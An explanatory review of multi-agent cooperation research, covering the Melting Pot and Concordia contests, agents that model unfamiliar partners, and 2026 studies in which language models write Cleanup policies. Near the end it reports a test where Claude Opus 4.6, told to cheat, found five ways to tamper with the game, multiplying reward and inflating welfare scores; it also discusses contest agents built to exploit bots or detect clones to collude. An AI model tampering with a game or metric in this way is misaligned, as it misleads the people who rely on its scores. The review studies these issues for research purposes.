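In the first Melting Pot experiments, in 2021, Leibo and colleagues compared agents trained on their own rewards with "prosocial" agents trained on the group's average reward. The prosocial agents were often less robust to unfamiliar partners. In two coordination games, Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky, some of them matched the self-interested agents during training but scored much closer to random play in the test scenarios. They had learned only cooperative strategies, so defectors could exploit them.

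In Clean Up, however, only the prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random. When Agapiou and colleagues repeated the comparison in the larger suite, the prosocial agents again did worse overall but best in several games, including Clean Up and Prisoner's Dilemma. MeltingTeam's choices in those two games are consistent with these results.

Leibo and colleagues also measured the background bots' returns in visitor mode, excluding purely competitive games. On average, the bots earned more with prosocial agents than with self-interested ones. Agents can therefore cooperate with strangers and still score low because the strangers exploit them. The contest's hard-coded entries often scored high while the bots they played with earned low returns.

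### The organisers' lessons

Trivedi and colleagues concluded that hard-coded policies had overfitted to focal return more than learned policies had. They had assumed that learned agents would not exploit the difference between focal agents and bots, but they had not accounted for people writing rules to exploit it.

The entries suggest that being able to recognise outsiders also mattered. MeltingTeam wanted its agents to defect against bots but could not teach them to identify bots, and rookie hand-coded recognition into a learned system. Learned agents may have done less harm partly because they were worse at recognising who was on their side. If so, better learning methods could remove this difference.

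The organisers also concluded that using several measures of social welfare would have done more to prevent anti-social behaviour. AIcrowd told entrants that success required behaviour that benefits the group, even with unfamiliar partners, but the scoring rule on the same page counted only focal reward. Teams that exploited the bots were therefore optimising the measure that decided the prizes, and they might have designed more cooperative agents under a different rule.

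Ranking teams by total welfare could have missed the harm in the Territory: Rooms episode, where most of the bot's reward passed to its attackers. In Prisoner's Dilemma, it would also have favoured agents that let others exploit them, because a cooperator and a defector earn 5 points in total while two defectors earn only 2. But the organisers wanted agents that were "not too exploitable by antisocial others".

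Trivedi and colleagues mention two alternatives to simply summing the players' rewards, Nash welfare, which multiplies them, and Rawlsian welfare, which counts only the worst-off player's reward. Both would fall sharply if focal agents eliminated a bot before it had earned much. Reporting background return alongside focal return would also expose such attacks and still show whether the focal agents had protected their own interests.

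## Later tests of cooperation with unfamiliar partners

### The Concordia Contest

Several organisers of the 2023 contest ran a successor at NeurIPS 2024, the Concordia Contest, in which agents ran on a language model and interacted through text. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) reports that the contest attracted 197 participants and that 25 teams submitted final agents. In Concordia, a text-based simulator, each agent receives a description of its situation and writes what it will try to do. A language model called the Game Master determines what happens, and another language model turns the outcome into a score.

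The contest had five worlds. In Pub Coordination, friends try to meet at the same pub although they prefer different ones, and some pubs close unexpectedly. In Haggling, merchants bargain over the price of fruit. In Labor Collective Action, workers can strike for higher wages, which would benefit everyone, or keep working and earning. In State Formation, the elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders while trying to satisfy their own villagers. In Reality Show, players face a series of small games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, and have time to talk before each choice.

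Every team had to use Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, and could call it only a limited number of times per step. Teams wrote the surrounding code, which could store memories, do calculations and decide what to ask the model. Requiring the same model stopped wealthier teams from winning with a more powerful one, but it also means the scores reflect what such code could achieve with one small model from 2024.

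Teams practised on public scenarios and could submit an agent for scoring once a day. The final used 14 held-out scenarios, set in the same five worlds but with new times, places, bots and numbers of players. As in 2023, agents met unfamiliar partners in familiar kinds of situations.

### Results with a small language model

Smith and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 0 was the lowest theoretically possible result in a scenario and 1 the highest. The average agent scored 0.426, which is not comparable with the 2023 scores because 1 then stood for the best baseline. The average score was close to 0.9 in one scenario and above 0.5 in several others, but below 0.5 in most.

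Only five agents scored significantly higher than the organisers' baseline, which they called the rational agent. Most of the others scored about the same as the baseline or significantly lower.

Before the contest began, the organisers tagged each world with the abilities they expected it to require, so they could not have fitted the tags to the results. The average agent's expected score was ten to twenty percentage points lower where the tags included persuasion, convention following, negotiation, coordination or discouraging antisocial behaviour. But five worlds are too few to separate the effects of these abilities. Convention following applied only to Reality Show and coordination only to Pub Coordination, so anything else that made those worlds difficult could also have lowered scores there. Persuasion applied to every world except Haggling, so its estimate depends heavily on how easy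 Haggling was.

Several participants reported that their agents scored much higher in development than in the final. Smith and colleagues suggest that these agents may have overfitted to the public scenarios, in which case the low final scores would not reflect a basic limit on how well language models can cooperate.

This is some evidence that scores did not carry over to new partners, but there are no published figures for the size of the drop. Participants also complained that the organisers had changed the evaluation model during the contest, which disrupted their earlier comparisons. Some of the final scenarios contained bots that offered no opportunity to cooperate, so agents might have scored lower with those bots even if they had adapted well.

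### What changed from the 2023 design

Smith and colleagues' 2024 contest addressed some of the weaknesses of the 2023 contest, though they do not present it as a correction. In 2023, the organisers chose scenarios in which an agent could do well while promoting welfare. In 2024, they aimed for scenarios in which an agent could do well only by finding opportunities for mutual gain, except for those with uncooperative bots, which tested whether agents could protect themselves.

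It is hard to tell how fully they achieved this. Smith and colleagues write that defecting typically reduced both total welfare and the defector's own performance, so there may be exceptions. In Labor Collective Action, for example, a worker who keeps working while enough others strike could earn wages during the strike and still get the raise.

The organisers also changed the scoring, ranking agents mainly by Elo, a rating system best known from chess. They based the ratings on pairwise wins and losses. Because the size of a win did not count, teams had less to gain from the kind of uneven results that had helped in 2023.

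The biggest improvement was a second stage in which the top five entries and the baseline played with one another, so the finalists faced partners that other teams had built to win. In 2023, agents had played only with the organisers' bots and copies of their own team's agents.

| Entry | Elo in the first stage | Elo among finalists |
|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1588 | 1433 |
| fluffyagent_v16 | 1577 | 1538 |
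| SSCT_super_agent | 1566 | 1476 |
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 | 1561 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion | 1562 | 1533 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 | 1459 |

The entry that led the first stage finished last among the finalists, below the baseline. Its code chose among several "expert" personalities to counter the opponents it met. The winner, taehun_cgcal, looked for common ground with the other agents while keeping track of its own expected profit.

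The five entries were almost level after the first stage, so the change in order is smaller than it looks. in2ai_megamind led taehun_cgcal by 24 points, which on the usual Elo scale corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. Three other ranking methods placed in2ai_megamind fourth among the six finalists and the baseline last. But all the methods gave the same top three, so a good result with the organisers' bots was a poor guide to which entry would do best with other teams' agents.

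### What the Concordia Contest still did not measure

The most important limitation of the 2023 scoring is that the organisers based it on individual returns. Their report does not give the partners' returns separately, so readers cannot tell whether the best agents also left their partners better off. In the general protocol that Smith and colleagues propose, an agent's score depends instead on the proportion of players that end up cooperating. Some participants complained that the Elo scores did not always match their own idea of cooperation.

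Some teams again designed agents to recognise their own side. An entry called Secret AIgent included a way to detect clones so that identical agents could cooperate, and another called Sherlock changed strategy depending on whether it detected likely colluders. They finished 20th and 23rd of 26 in the first stage, below the baseline. Neither matched the success that recognition had brought Marlshmallows in 2023, although other weaknesses in these entries may explain their results.

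Smith and colleagues also had a language model read the agents' logs and rate traits such as fairness, empathy and aggressiveness. Agents with better ratings tended to earn higher returns. This is weak evidence that those agents treated their partners well, because the model's explanations were based on dialogue, and participants often found that their agents' actions did not match what the agents said.

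### Agents that try to predict their partners

Other researchers have used Melting Pot to test agents that work out what kind of partner they are facing. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024) tested an early example that uses a language model, Hypothetical Minds, on 30 scenarios in four games. None of the games was in the 2023 contest, but one was a two-player version of the contest's Prisoner's Dilemma.

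The agent used GPT-4 to write guesses about the other player's strategy, such as "always defects", and to predict that player's next move from each guess. It gave every guess a value V and updated it after each prediction:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

Here r is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong, and the learning rate α is 0.3. The agent treats a guess as confirmed once V reaches 0.7. A guess that starts at 0 needs four correct predictions in a row, which raise V to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and then 0.76. A single mistake then lowers V to 0.23, so the agent can quickly abandon a guess when its partner changes strategy.

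In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Hypothetical Minds earned more than the other language-model agents and had the best result in 5 of 10 scenarios. Against partners that copied its previous move, it cooperated more consistently than the other language-model agents and sometimes forgave a defection, which helped it avoid long cycles of retaliation. When partners defected at first but could be persuaded to cooperate, it punished them by defecting and then returned to cooperation.

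OPRE, one of the learning algorithms from *Melting Pot 2.0*, still earned the most overall in this game. Cross and colleagues suggest that OPRE collected tokens more efficiently, since GPT-4 often sent its agent across the map for tokens when other tokens were closer. A low score in a grid world can therefore result from poor navigation as well as poor cooperation.

The agent had not trained with its partners and received no description of their strategies, but its designers could have studied them because the scenarios had been public since 2022. The main results cover only the agent's own reward. Where it restored mutual cooperation, its partner probably gained too. But in the two rock-paper-scissors games, which made up 17 of the 30 scenarios, one player's gain in each encounter is the other's loss, so high scores there show skill at predicting and exploiting others.

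Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) instead used reinforcement learning in *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*. They trained an agent with a varied pool of partners and added a second network that adjusted part of the agent's policy according to how the others behaved. In Clean Up, the agent earned 233 points on average, compared with 152 for the best of three earlier methods. It also scored highest in the five other Melting Pot games they tried, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it earned 12.3 points, compared with 9.8 for the next best method.

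When the researchers removed the varied pool of training partners, the agent's reward fell from 14.6 to 7.9 in Stag Hunt and from 12.3 to 10.2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This is better evidence about the effect of such training than MeltingTeam's abandoned attempts in 2023.

It is less clear how well the new agent would cope with strangers in general. Wang and colleagues used only one test scenario per game, with partners they describe as "potentially unseen", and do not report the partners' rewards separately. Those rewards matter in Chicken, where a player can gain by defecting on a cooperator. The researchers say their agent outscored the earlier methods there because it could switch between cooperation and betrayal, while the earlier methods tended towards mutual cooperation. Some of its advantage may therefore have come at its partners' expense.

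*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method for cooperating with partners that move out of sight. The researchers trained an agent with artificially generated partners and had it estimate where an unseen partner was and what that partner would do next. They then tested it in a two-player Melting Pot mining game with three official bots that they had kept out of training. The agent earned 213.5 points on average, about 25% more than the better of two earlier methods.

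Yang and colleagues define the task with a single reward that both players share, so the agent has no reason to take reward from its partner, and a separate measure of the partner's welfare would add little. They also asked 66 people to play a cooking game with three agents. The participants most often ranked the new agent first for ease of cooperation and rated it highest in all six survey categories. This is good evidence that the agent can work with strangers who want the same outcome, but it does not show how the agent would behave if their interests conflicted.

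### Language models that write the rules

Nobody appears to have published a test of a 2026 frontier model on the Melting Pot Contest's scenarios, so the 2023 scores and the Concordia average of 0.426 do not show the limits of current systems. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) covers one of the contest's worlds, Clean Up with seven agents, but it uses small language models and episodes of only 150 steps.

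In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026), two larger models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote Python programs to play a version of Cleanup with ten players, much as Marlshmallows and monkey_king wrote rules by hand. Players in this version lose a point each time they use the cleaning beam. After each trial, the model received its program's results and revised the code.

Some runs gave the model only the average reward per player, while others added measures of the group's results, including total reward per step and how equally the players shared it. With the added measures, the total rose from 1.79 to 2.75 points per step for Gemini's programs and from 1.14 to 1.37 for Claude's. Rewards were also shared more equally in both cases. Gallego explains that a low average reward could mean either too little cleaning or too much, and the added measures helped distinguish the two. When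 given these measures, the models wrote programs that changed the number of cleaners as pollution rose or fell.

In a second study, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 as an automated researcher that redesigned the prompts, feedback and helper code for the model writing the policies. Its goal was to maximise total reward in some runs and the reward of the worst-off player in others. The table gives the average results when Gemini wrote the policies.

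| Goal | Total reward per step | Equality (1 = perfectly equal) | Worst-off player's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Worst-off player's reward | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |

Over a 1,000-step episode, a total reward of 3.20 per step averages 320 points per player. Yet the worst-off player lost 211 points, because the programs assigned some players to clean permanently. When the goal was to help the worst-off player, most of the programs had the players take turns cleaning, which reduced the total reward by only about 1%. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the policies, the total fell more, from 3.12 to 2.57 per step.

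These results support the 2023 organisers' view that the choice of welfare measure affects how agents behave. However, welfare figures can improve without agents behaving better. In a separate test, Gallego told Claude Opus 4.6 to look for ways to cheat, and it found five ways to tamper with the game, which increased reward by up to 59 times and also improved measured welfare.

Neither study tested cooperation with unfamiliar partners. All ten players ran the same program, which had access to the whole game and each player's number. Gallego points out that this turns the dilemma into a problem of joint scheduling, since no player can stop cooperating on its own. A program that has its players take turns cleaning might do much worse if some of them ran different code and never cleaned. Gallego leaves games between different programs to future work.
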